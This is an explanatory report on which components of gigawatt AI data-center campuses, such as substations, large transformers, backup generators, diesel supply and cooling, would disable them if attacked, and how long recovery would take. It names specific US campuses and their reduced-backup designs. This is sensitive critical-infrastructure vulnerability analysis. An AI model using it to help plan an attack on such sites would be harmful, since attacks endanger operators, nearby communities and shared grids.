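# Critical components of gigawatt AI data-center campuses as military targets

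## How a gigawatt AI campus works and why armed forces now notice it

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site that can draw about a gigawatt (a billion watts) of electricity and uses most of it to run computers for artificial intelligence. One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits. The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) and custom chips that do the same kind of arithmetic. They sit in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall, and the rooms or buildings that hold the racks are called chip halls. The support systems are the power, cooling and network equipment outside the racks that keeps them running. The chips cannot run without these systems, so a campus can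 stop working even if every chip is intact.

### From the grid to the chip

Electrical power is voltage times current, so a line at a higher voltage can carry the same power with less current and lose less power as heat. Grids therefore move bulk power at more than 100,000 volts. A processor runs on about one volt, and much of the power equipment on a campus exists to lower the voltage to that level.

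Data centers that need more than 100 megawatts should connect to the transmission grid, the network of high-voltage lines, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage for such sites. The line ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, often to around 13,800 volts. Power then passes through switchgear, cabinets of breakers and switches that route it to different circuits and disconnect any circuit that develops a fault. Smaller transformers then lower the voltage to about 480 volts.

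Power for the racks then goes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has a converter from alternating to direct current, a bank of batteries, and a converter back to alternating current. If the incoming power fails, the batteries carry the load for minutes until another source takes over. Distribution units split the power by row and rack, and regulators close to each processor make the final reduction to about one volt. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence as standard for the largest data centers, though designs vary and some put the batteries inside the racks.

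The designs are also changing. Racks have usually run on 48-volt direct current, but at that voltage a one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes and an impractical amount of copper. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to 800 volts inside the rack and to a new kind of transformer that uses power electronics in place of the bulky iron-cored type. Most equipment in service still uses the older designs.

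Backup generators, usually diesel, can also feed this chain when the main supply fails. On-site generation, most often from gas turbines, can supply the campus in normal operation. Companies often combine turbines with a grid connection, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. They may start on gas and join the grid later.

### From the chip to the outside air

Processors have no moving parts and store almost no energy, so the electricity they draw immediately turns into heat. The power lost in transformers and converters also becomes heat. A campus that draws a gigawatt of electricity must therefore remove nearly a gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a site's computing load from the size of its cooling equipment, because the heat that the site must remove lies between the power used by its computers and the power used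 by the whole facility.

The heat is also concentrated. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs on about half a square meter of floor and uses over 100 kilowatts. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly use about 10 kilowatts, which fans and air conditioning can handle. They can't handle 100, so AI halls use liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the processors, leaves the rack, and passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the hall. There, a refrigeration machine called a chiller usually removes the heat from the water. Some chillers transfer the heat to another water loop that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. Others use fans to draw outside air across their coils, which saves water but tends to use more electricity.

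*Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) models a campus whose cooling equipment and chips draw electricity from the same grid connection through separate branches. A grid failure therefore threatens both at once, unless backup sources cover both. If the cooling fails while the power stays on, the racks overheat, and the chips have to slow down and then stop. Spare capacity in either power or cooling cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

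### Data, and what the chips do with it

Short links carry data between the processors within a rack, and switches and cables join the racks into a cluster. Fiber-optic lines connect the buildings to each other and the campus to other sites and users. How much an interruption matters depends on what the chips are doing, and AI companies use them for two quite different jobs.

Training produces a model by processing an enormous body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. Tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs share the job in near lockstep. Each computes its own portion, then they all stop to exchange results before computing again. This cycle is visible from outside in the cluster's power use. Jensen and colleagues estimate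 that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Because every chip needs the others' results, a fault in one part of the cluster can stall the whole job. Operators save copies of the work at intervals, called checkpoints, so that they can restart from the last one.

Serving users, which engineers call inference, needs less coordination between chips than training does. One chatbot reply takes something like 10¹⁴ calculations and doesn't depend on any other reply. Distance also adds little delay. Epoch AI put a signal's travel time from Texas to Tokyo at about 50 milliseconds, against some ten seconds for a model to write a thousand words. In principle, a company that loses a campus can therefore answer its users from another one if it has a copy of the model and spare chips there. A large training run is much harder to move. Companies can join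 distant campuses by fiber for a single run, though each added link is another possible point of failure. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses by the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, described such connections as a growing focus for the industry.

An ordinary cloud data center mainly stores data and runs software for many customers, handling millions of small tasks. A conventional site needs upwards of twenty megawatts, a fiftieth of a gigawatt, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. When such a site fails, banks and payment systems may go down within minutes, and customers may lose records they kept nowhere else. The public might not notice the loss of an AI training campus for months. In practice the categories overlap. Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed a gigawatt in total,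 with about half of it for AI, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Data Center Richness.

### What a gigawatt amounts to

Figures for the size of a campus come in two versions. IT power counts only the computing equipment: servers, switches and the machines that manage them. Total power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which make it 20 to 50 percent higher. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the largest AI data centers by IT power, with computing capacity expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match it:

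| Campus | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

Power is an imperfect guide to capability. New Carlisle and Abilene use different chips, and the campus with more electricity has less computing capacity. The power figures are also estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives each one an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and errors of that size could change the order at the top of the table. That ranking, dated November 6, still had New Carlisle in first place and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

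The five campuses, all in the United States, hold more than a quarter of the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. China's sites are smaller so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

For every watt a GPU uses at full load, Epoch AI estimates that the rest of its server, the network, cooling and electrical losses use another 1.44 watts, so about 41 percent of a campus's electricity reaches the GPUs. At that ratio, a campus with a gigawatt of total power can run 5,000 to 6,000 of the 72-GPU racks, or around 400,000 GPUs. The developer of the Abilene campus planned eight buildings for 1.2 gigawatts, or 150 megawatts each. The site covers 3.5 square kilometers, by Epoch AI's measurement, and the main buildings take up a tenth of that. Meta's Hyperion, under construction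 in Louisiana, covers about 11 square kilometers.

These sizes will soon be out of date, because the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. OpenAI has announced a campus in Georgia with 3.2 gigawatts of grid power, which the utility will deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032 (ANI, *OpenAI Plans 3.2 GW AI Data Centre in Georgia*, 2026). OpenAI has also leased a site planned for ten gigawatts (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026).

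### Spare equipment, time, and two kinds of loss

Machines break down, so engineers install more than the number the load needs, which they call N. If a hall needs ten chillers on its hottest day, an N+1 design has eleven, so one can fail or undergo maintenance without affecting the chips. A 2N design has two complete systems of ten, each able to carry the whole load. Both designs assume that the units backing each other up fail for separate reasons. A single fire, flood or armed attack can disable all eleven chillers in an N+1 design, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

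Once the spare capacity is gone, lead time matters, meaning the time from ordering equipment to its delivery. For large transformers and power cables, it roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Song and colleagues. They add that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid works it depends on take five to ten years. After damage, an operator cares about restoration time, which is how long it takes to get the chips working again through repair, replacement or relocation. This may be far shorter than the lead time if a spare is in storage or a damaged unit can be repaired. It may also be longer, because somebody has to clear the site, then install and test the new equipment.

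This report distinguishes between disabled and destroyed campuses. A disabled campus cannot run, but its chips survive, and it will work again when the power, cooling or network connection returns. A destroyed campus has lost its chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a campus at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and network equipment and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. Even a campus that loses all its support systems therefore keeps roughly two thirds of what its owner paid for. It may still stand idle for a long time while it waits for one large transformer. Damage can also be mixed, with one hall burned out and its neighbors shut down but intact.

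### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, military attacks on data centers were mostly confined to planning exercises. In March Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf, and in October Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex. None of these was a gigawatt AI campus, although Yandex kept its AI supercomputers in the buildings Ukraine struck. Strategists had already proposed that rival states might deter each other by threatening one another's AI projects. After the Gulf strikes, Vogt and Kollars called data centers "key terrain" for military commanders, and an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, urged governments to find out which of their defense systems depend on commercial sites. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*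 (2026), attributed the exposure to three properties that AI campuses fully share, namely that they are big, they cannot move, and their systems depend on one another. The risk has begun to affect investors too. Iran has openly threatened Stargate UAE, which its backers first planned as a ten-square-mile campus, and the plan is now reportedly under review.

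## Grid connection, substations and transformers

A campus receives grid electricity through a substation, whose large transformers can take longer to replace than almost anything else on the site. Losing the substation would disable the campus without destroying its chips. The length of the outage depends mostly on which equipment is lost and whether a spare or another power supply is available.

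### What a substation contains

The incoming lines end at busbars, thick metal conductors that join several circuits. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), an official British investigation of a substation fire, compares busbars to crossroads because operators can use them to switch power to another path when equipment fails or needs maintenance. From the busbars, the power goes to the transformers.

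A transformer has two coils of copper wire around an iron core. Alternating current in the first coil creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of the two voltages matches the ratio of turns in the coils, so in the simplest arrangement, a transformer that lowers 345,000 volts to 13,800 has 25 turns on the high-voltage side for every turn on the low-voltage side. The coils sit in a steel tank of oil, which insulates them and carries their heat to radiators on the outside.

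Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A campus drawing a gigawatt would need about 1,760 amperes in each of the three conductors of a 345,000-volt line. At 13,800 volts it would need about 44,000 amperes, far too much for one cable, so the low-voltage side of the substation divides the power among many circuits.

Each circuit needs a circuit breaker, a switch that can stop the current even during a fault. A short circuit can draw many times the normal current and wreck equipment within seconds. Sensors detect the surge and signal the breaker to open. When its contacts separate, the current continues through the gap as an arc of hot gas, which the breaker has to extinguish. When a transformer failed at North Hyde, the substation in NESO's investigation, the protection equipment disconnected it in about 110 milliseconds.

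Substations also have simpler switches called disconnectors, which workers open after a breaker has stopped the current so they can work safely on the equipment beyond. Breakers and disconnectors are both part of the switchgear. A failed breaker usually takes out one circuit, and operators can often feed the load through another. A failed transformer also reduces the total power the substation can deliver.

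### How many transformers a gigawatt needs

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is voltage times current, and this figure is a little higher than the megawatts a campus uses. In an alternating-current system, some of the current moves energy back and forth between the grid and the equipment without doing any work. It still heats the transformer. The power factor is the share of the megavolt-amperes that does useful work. For a hypothetical campus that uses 1,000 megawatts at a power factor of 0.95:

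1,000 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,053 MVA

The campus needs the capacity of 3.5 transformers rated at 300 MVA each, so the designers must install four. Together, the four can carry 1,200 MVA and would run at about 88 percent of their rating. An N+1 design adds a fifth. Each transformer would then normally run at about 70 percent, and if one failed, the other four could carry the whole campus.

Losing one of the four transformers need not shut down the campus, even without a spare. The other three could deliver 900 MVA, or 855 megawatts at the same power factor. The operator could keep most of the chips running if those three can supply all the buildings and the site can shed the other 145 megawatts in an orderly way.

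Using smaller transformers reduces the extra capacity needed for redundancy. The same campus would need three 500 MVA transformers, and a spare would bring the installed capacity to 2,000 MVA, nearly twice the load. With 100 MVA units it would need eleven, and a spare would bring the total to only 1,200 MVA. Smaller units are also easier to move and replace, but together they take up more land, need more breakers and lose somewhat more energy than a few large ones.

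Further in, the hypothetical campus would need about 350 much smaller transformers, at 3 MVA each, to step the voltage down to 480 volts. Losing one would affect around 0.3 percent of the load, and an operator can keep several spares in a warehouse. These smaller transformers have also become harder to buy. The US Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* puts the wait for distribution transformers, the class that serves local networks, at three to six months in 2019 and one to two years or longer in 2024.

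### Why large transformers are slow to replace

Building a large transformer is more like a construction project than factory production. Gordon's *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that each utility orders equipment to its own specifications and that manufacturing takes skilled manual labor. Engineers first settle the voltages, the cooling, the physical dimensions and how the unit will behave during a fault. Workers then wind the coils, stack the core from thin steel sheets, and dry the insulation before filling the tank with oil.

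A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned so that the metal magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes little energy. Only one mill in the United States makes it. Many manufacturers import finished cores, partly to avoid tariffs on the steel itself. *Making the connection* (2025), a study by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, reports that the right grade of copper wire for the coils has also been scarce. Other parts also have long lead times. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports a two-year wait for one type of high-voltage component.

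Before a transformer leaves the factory, engineers test it at voltages well above those of normal service. If it fails, the factory may have to open the tank and rebuild part of the windings. The largest transformers weigh around 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). For transport, hauliers usually drain the oil and remove the outer fittings to save weight, but they may still need a special railcar or trailer and a route whose bridges can bear the load. On arrival, crews reassemble the unit, refill it and test it again.

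Utilities told the US Government Accountability Office that a large transformer can cost as much as $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands of dollars to move. The expense deters some utilities from keeping spares, but it should matter much less to the owner of an AI campus. Even at twice that price, one extra transformer would add $20 million to a site that costs tens of billions. Such an owner would find it harder to get a place in the factory's schedule than to pay for the transformer.

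### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

Large transformers typically took 7 to 14 months to arrive before the pandemic, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026), an article by Fayyaz, an analyst at the research firm PTR. Demand then rose faster than factories could expand. US demand for substation power transformers grew 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, by Wood Mackenzie's count, and demand for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output for the grid, grew 274 percent.

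Estimates of the current wait differ a good deal. The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed large companies in the industry. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* tracks prices and deliveries for buyers, and Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada's Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) examines the problem for a country that imports much of its equipment.

| Equipment | Lead time | Source |
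|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks (about 2.5 years), mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Generator step-up transformers, average | 143 weeks (about 2.75 years), mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large power transformers | Up to 4 years, 2024 survey | IEA |
| Large power transformers | 2 to 4 years, October 2026 | Electrifying Canada |
| Largest power transformers | More than 2 years | Rystad Energy |
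| Some specialized transformers | 3 to 4 years, March 2026 | Fayyaz |
| Switchgear, average | 44 weeks (about 10 months), mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |

Wood Mackenzie's summary gives no separate average for circuit breakers, but it shows that their prices rose 47 percent between 2021 and early 2025 and that medium-voltage breakers were in short supply. Breakers are smaller and more standardized than large transformers, so an operator is more likely to find one in stock.

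Two delivery estimates fall well outside the table. A manager at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units take three to six years. The equipment broker Patrick Tarver, however, says in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months. He blames the delays on utilities, whose approved-vendor lists exclude other suppliers.

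The estimates differ partly because they start from different points. Tarver counts from the approval of the engineering drawings, while Wood Mackenzie counts from the order, so its figure includes the design work. Some sources also give averages and others the longest waits. The rest of the range comes from differences between transformers and buyers. An unusual voltage or a very high rating adds time, and a customer who reserved factory capacity years ago can get a unit sooner than a newcomer. Both men also have a commercial interest, since a broker gains if buyers look beyond the big manufacturers and a manufacturer gains if they order early. POWER Magazine found Tarver's claim hard to validate, because utilities have legitimate reasons, such as testing and cybersecurity rules, for limiting whom they buy from. For a campus that needs a 300 MVA unit and has made no arrangements, two to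 four years is a reasonable planning range, though Tarver's offer suggests that a flexible buyer might sometimes get one sooner.

New factories should help, though slowly. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have the country's largest plant of this kind running in Virginia by 2028. Gordon still expects the US shortage to last through 2030. A Johns Hopkins University study, which Tuddenham describes in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026), found that supply would keep up if electricity demand grew modestly, but would fall almost 15 percent short by 2030 if demand stayed high. Data centers could account for up to two thirds of the equipment shortfall.

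The same study modeled a trade disruption that cut materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70 percent, and the transformer gap widened to about 25 percent. Most finished transformers in the United States are imports, so a war that damaged a campus could also interrupt the trade its owner would need to rebuild. Utilities with damaged substations would be ordering transformers at the same time. Replacement may therefore take longer in wartime than peacetime lead times suggest.

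### Repair, spares and temporary units

Ordering a new transformer is the slowest way to recover, and operators try several other options first. If the core and windings are sound, a crew may be able to repair the unit on site in days or weeks, provided parts are available. A unit with damaged windings usually has to go to a factory or specialist workshop for many months.

A spare transformer already on site avoids the manufacturer's queue. The crew still has to install and test it, or switch it in if it is already connected. Operators can also share spares. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US investor-owned utilities, has run a Spare Transformer Equipment Program since 2006. Its members commit to hold a certain number of transformers and to sell them to another member after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. A separate company, Grid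 Assurance, stores transformers for utilities that pay a subscription. These schemes work only if the spare has the right voltages and rating and fits the available space. An AI company might benefit through its local utility, but if it owns an unusual substation, nobody else's spare may match.

Mobile transformers are mounted on trailers and can restore some supply within days. Road weight limits keep most of them far below 300 MVA, so a handful would power only a fraction of a gigawatt campus. That might be enough to run the cooling, the security systems and a few halls during the main repair.

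Designers can also make large transformers easier to move. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and several industry partners tested a "recovery transformer" made of three smaller units, one for each phase of the supply. Crews took the units by road from St. Louis to Houston, then installed and energized them, all in less than a week. This was a planned exercise at a prepared site, so it shows what is possible under good conditions.

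Analysts disagree on whether governments should keep a reserve. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* argues for a strategic reserve of grid components and for giving the most important data centers priority access to transformers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid* proposes a modest federal stockpile of standardized units to buy time after disasters or attacks. Gordon thinks a useful government reserve would be very difficult to create because the products vary so much, and would rather help smaller utilities join the industry's sharing schemes. GAO heard a similar objection from federal and industry officials.

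Standardization would answer much of that objection, since one stored transformer could then replace any of many, but it would do little for the thousands of custom units already in service. A company that builds several campuses is better placed to standardize than a national government, because it can choose the same transformer for all its sites from the start and keep one or two spares for the whole fleet. Priority access for AI campuses would take transformers away from towns and hospitals during a shortage.

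### Metcalf and North Hyde

An attack in April 2013 damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Grid operators avoided a large blackout by routing power around the site and asking local power plants to generate more. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that crews took 27 days to repair the damage and return the substation to service. Waiting for new transformers would have taken much longer.

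Metcalf was one substation in a dense network that could supply its customers by other routes. A campus with a single dedicated substation has fewer alternatives, because the grid can reroute power only to places that another line reaches.

By contrast, the fire at the North Hyde substation in west London caused a modest loss of power but had a very large effect. Late on March 20, 2025, one of the substation's three large transformers failed and caught fire. Police found no evidence of anything suspicious. A standby transformer switched in at once, as designed, and no customer lost power. But the fire damaged the neighboring transformer, which shut down 28 minutes later. The standby unit was intact but shared that transformer's connection to the grid, so it went down too. This cut power to 71,655 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed.

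The official findings on Heathrow are the most useful part of the case for campus planners. The airport had three independent supply points, and the two that did not depend on North Hyde had power throughout. NESO found that the airport could not move its load between them quickly, because its internal network kept them separate and engineers had to switch circuits by hand. Some systems that the whole airport needed were on the supply that failed. The airport's managers knew this and had a plan that would take 10 to 12 hours, but they considered the loss of a supply point unlikely. The network companies said they had not known how such a loss would affect the airport.

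Engineers restored power to all of Heathrow's terminals by 10:56 the next morning, about 11 hours after the failure, and to the whole internal network by 14:23. *NESO's North Hyde report*, the UK government's response to the findings, says that safety checks took longer and that flights were affected for days. An AI campus could also have two grid connections on paper but no quick way to run its cooling or network from the second one. NESO recommended that important sites arrange their systems so that losing one supply point cannot stop everything, or install automatic switching with batteries to provide power during the switch.

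Recovery times for the three transformers also differed widely. The undamaged standby unit was supplying customers again by 02:22 on March 22, about 26 hours after the outage began. As of June 2025, the owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, planned to return the damaged neighbor to service that summer and replace the burned unit by early 2026. A replacement within a year would be far quicker than a typical new order, which suggests that the company had a spare or a factory slot. The company also planned to put the new unit farther from the others, since separation is the preferred protection against a spreading fire.

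NESO traced the failure to a problem that staff had recorded in 2018 and never fixed. The site had a spare transformer, but the site's fire suppression system had been out of order since at least 2022, and the owner had no single assessment of the combined risk.

### Why a new grid connection takes years

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. When a developer asks for that much power at one site, the grid company has to study whether its lines and transformers can carry it, whether voltages will stay within limits, and what would happen if a line failed or the whole campus suddenly disconnected. Many developers apply at once, some for projects they will never build. When one withdraws, the company may have to redo its studies for others in the queue.

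If the studies show that the network is too weak, it needs new lines or substations, perhaps far from the campus. New lines need land and permits from every area they cross. According to NS Energy's *Bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades*, the IEA found that permitting is still the main cause of delay in transmission projects, particularly in richer countries. Buyers also wait two to three years for cables, and more than five for some direct-current types. Because of these delays, grid works can take far longer to build than the data center they serve.

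Rebuilding a damaged connection skips most of the steps needed for a new one. The campus already has its land, route, permits and utility agreement, and the grid beyond the substation was carrying the load until the damage occurred. The owner only has to repair or replace the equipment. This might take weeks with a suitable spare. Without one, the owner may wait years, but only for the transformer.

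Restoring power may take longer if the rebuilt connection differs from the old one. During the Heathrow outage, engineers asked whether they could run the airport's network in parallel with the local grid. The distribution company said it would first need studies, because power could flow through the airport's equipment and damage it, so the option was unavailable that night. A campus that wants to use an emergency line or a transformer with a different rating could face the same delay unless it has the studies done in advance. Damage farther away would also matter, because a repaired substation needs a working line to supply it. On-site power plants can reduce dependence on the grid, but their power still has to pass through transformers and switchgear to reach the chips.

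## On-site power plants, backup generators and batteries

When grid power fails, most data centers run on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators, which need regular fuel deliveries once their tanks run low. Some AI campuses also have their own gas-fired power plants, and a few use these as their main supply. Backup systems handle outages of minutes or hours well, but they can't easily replace a grid connection for the months or years a new transformer may take to arrive.

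### From batteries to generators

The batteries in the UPS respond first. *Large Loads*, a 2026 report by Meier, Wright and colleagues for the Energy Systems Integration Group, explains that they take over when the grid voltage leaves the range that computing equipment can tolerate. Even without a blackout, a short circuit on a line some distance away can briefly pull the voltage down that far. If the voltage recovers, the UPS can return the load to the grid within seconds.

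If the voltage stays low, the control system starts the generators. A diesel engine usually starts in 10 to 20 seconds, and many models can accept a full load in under a minute, according to *Diesel Generators*, a university textbook chapter. Generators that share a load must match in voltage and frequency and run in step, so an automatic controller synchronizes them. After taking over, they typically run for at least 20 to 30 minutes, even if the grid recovers sooner.

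Meier and colleagues report that batteries commonly last one to two minutes at the largest data centers, five minutes at cloud and shared sites, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites for financial customers. One to two minutes is enough for a generator to start normally but leaves little time to fix one that doesn't.

A gigawatt campus needs about 33 megawatt-hours of battery storage to carry its full load for two minutes. A full day would take 24,000 megawatt-hours, so operators use engines for anything longer than a brief interruption. Large batteries are also a fire hazard, and some battery fires have spread to servers.

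On July 22, 2026, a fault on a single 230,000-volt line caused many data centers in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that the grid lost about 3,000 megawatts of demand at once, which made the frequency rise rapidly across the eastern half of the North American grid. Control systems returned the frequency to normal, but more slowly than usual. Switching to backup power protects each data center, but it can endanger the grid if many of them switch at the same time.

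### Diesel use at a gigawatt

Backup generators are small compared with a campus. The model in Caterpillar's *Cat C175-16 Diesel Generator Sets* produces up to 3 megawatts in backup service and burns 807 liters of diesel an hour at that output. For a hypothetical campus that uses 1,000 megawatts around the clock:

1,000 MW ÷ 3 MW per generator ≈ 334 generators

807 liters ÷ 3 MWh = 269 liters per MWh

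269 liters × 24,000 MWh ≈ 6.5 million liters a day

That is 1.7 million US gallons. The range of engine efficiencies in *Diesel Generators* would put the daily total between 1.6 and 1.9 million gallons.

The European Data Centre Association's *Data Centres Fuel Storage* (2020) says that Tier certification, the industry's main reliability rating, requires at least 12 hours of stored diesel. Many commercial data centers plan for 72 hours or more. At the hypothetical campus, 72 hours of fuel would fill about a hundred 50,000-gallon tanks.

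After that, the campus depends on deliveries. The trucks that usually refill data-center tanks hold 4,000 gallons, according to Data Center Frontier's *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier*. The campus would need more than 400 of them a day, or one every three and a half minutes. Highway tankers carry roughly twice as much, but the campus would still need about 200 deliveries a day, and the roads would have to stay open. In a regional emergency, hospitals and waterworks would compete for the same fuel.

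The owner of an AI campus could probably pay for diesel more easily than get it delivered, even if war raised its price. At the textbook's delivered price of $2.61 a gallon, a day's diesel would cost about $4.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* cites an estimate that AI data centers could generate $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or around $30 million a day. War can raise diesel prices far from the fighting. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported that the conflicts in the Middle East had raised them by as much as 40 percent in the United States and 80 percent elsewhere.

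An operator can make its fuel last longer by turning off most of the chips. If the campus cut its load to a tenth and could move fuel between its tanks, a three-day supply would last a month. Running a few generators near full power would use less fuel than running many at low output, because the Caterpillar model burns 55 percent more fuel per unit of electricity at a quarter of its rated output.

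Some generators will also fail to start. *Diesel Generators* gives a failure rate of around 1 percent for well-maintained machines and over 5 percent for neglected ones. Among 334 generators, about three would fail if they were well maintained and more than 16 if they were neglected. One spare for the whole campus would therefore be too few, and an operator would want spares in each building or group of generators. Spares don't help when all the generators have the same problem, such as contaminated fuel or diesel that has thickened in severe cold.

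### Why some training halls have less backup

Some operators now leave out much of this equipment for AI chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that highly available grid power lets the company forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its GPUs. Meier and colleagues say AI training centers typically have no UPS for their computing equipment, although sites that mix training with ordinary cloud work may install one.

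A training run can resume from a saved checkpoint after a power failure. The operator restarts the software, reconnects the processors, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates the loss for a run on about 16,000 GPUs with a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so each GPU has to repeat 15 minutes of work, or 4,096 GPU-hours in total. A campus of 400,000 GPUs working on one job would lose about 100,000 GPU-hours, worth a little under $1 million at the cloud prices used in *Checkmate*.

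Large training runs need to be able to recover from interruptions even when the power never fails. A typical GPU lasts 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). At that rate, a run using 400,000 GPUs would have one fail every 12 to 15 minutes. Restarts can be slow, and *FFTrainer* cites a case in which reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds.

Researchers have found much faster ways to recover from small failures. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports recovery in about 30 seconds in a test on 64 machines, against 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost work for an ordinary restart. *TierCheck* (2026) reports recovery from a software failure in 8.8 seconds for a model with 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). These results are of little use for predicting recovery from a blackout of the whole campus, which would erase working memory on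 every machine. The operator would then need a checkpoint on permanent storage, preferably with a copy at another site.

A bank can't recover in this way, because its customers are trying to pay for things while the servers are down, and it can't accept those payments later. AI systems that serve users have a similar problem unless another site can take over, but a training run has no customers waiting for each step.

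The cost of backup also helps explain the choice. A gigawatt of diesel capacity costs about $79 to $152 million a year before fuel, based on the estimates in *Diesel Generators*. If an hour of computing is worth $1.1 to $1.4 million, in line with the revenue estimate above, the generators pay for themselves only if they prevent roughly 60 to 130 hours of outage a year. Microsoft gives 99.99 percent availability for one design without traditional backup, which allows only 53 minutes of outage a year. On these figures, leaving out the generators makes sense in peacetime, but it looks much less sensible if the owner expects a war, because one damaged substation could cause an outage many times longer than the break-even point.

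Some data-center managers are more cautious. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) records a discussion among managers from ten organizations, who noted that a company in a hurry for results may still need a resilient building. According to the notes, if an entire site goes down, the model can be lost and training may have to start over. That should happen only if the checkpoints are lost too, so keeping a copy at another site removes most of the risk. The participants came from finance, manufacturing, health care and shared data centers, and may have had less experience with very large training runs than the AI companies. They agreed that resilience matters more once a model is serving users.

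Meier and colleagues point out that if several campuses are working on the same training run and one loses power, the others may have to pause. Reduced backup at one site can therefore leave chips idle at another that still has electricity.

### Power plants on the campus

Unlike backup generators, on-site power plants have to run for thousands of hours a year. Most burn natural gas. In a gas turbine, a compressor pushes air into a chamber where the fuel burns, and the hot gas turns blades that drive a generator. Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, are smaller than the turbines in large power stations and start quickly, and some fit on trailers. Developers also use piston engines, which burn gas in cylinders, and fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it.

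The main attraction of on-site power is that it can be ready sooner than a grid connection. At $10 to $12 billion in revenue a year, a gigawatt campus could lose close to a billion dollars for each month it waits for the grid. One AI company started running a data center in July 2024, four months before its substation delivered power.

On-site power plants were still rare in early 2026. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in operation and about 114 gigawatts planned. Many of the planned plants would work alongside the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, which counted only 12 projects, totaling 10.6 gigawatts, in which on-site power is the main supply. The energy investor Jigar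 Shah told Axios that much of the planned capacity would never be built.

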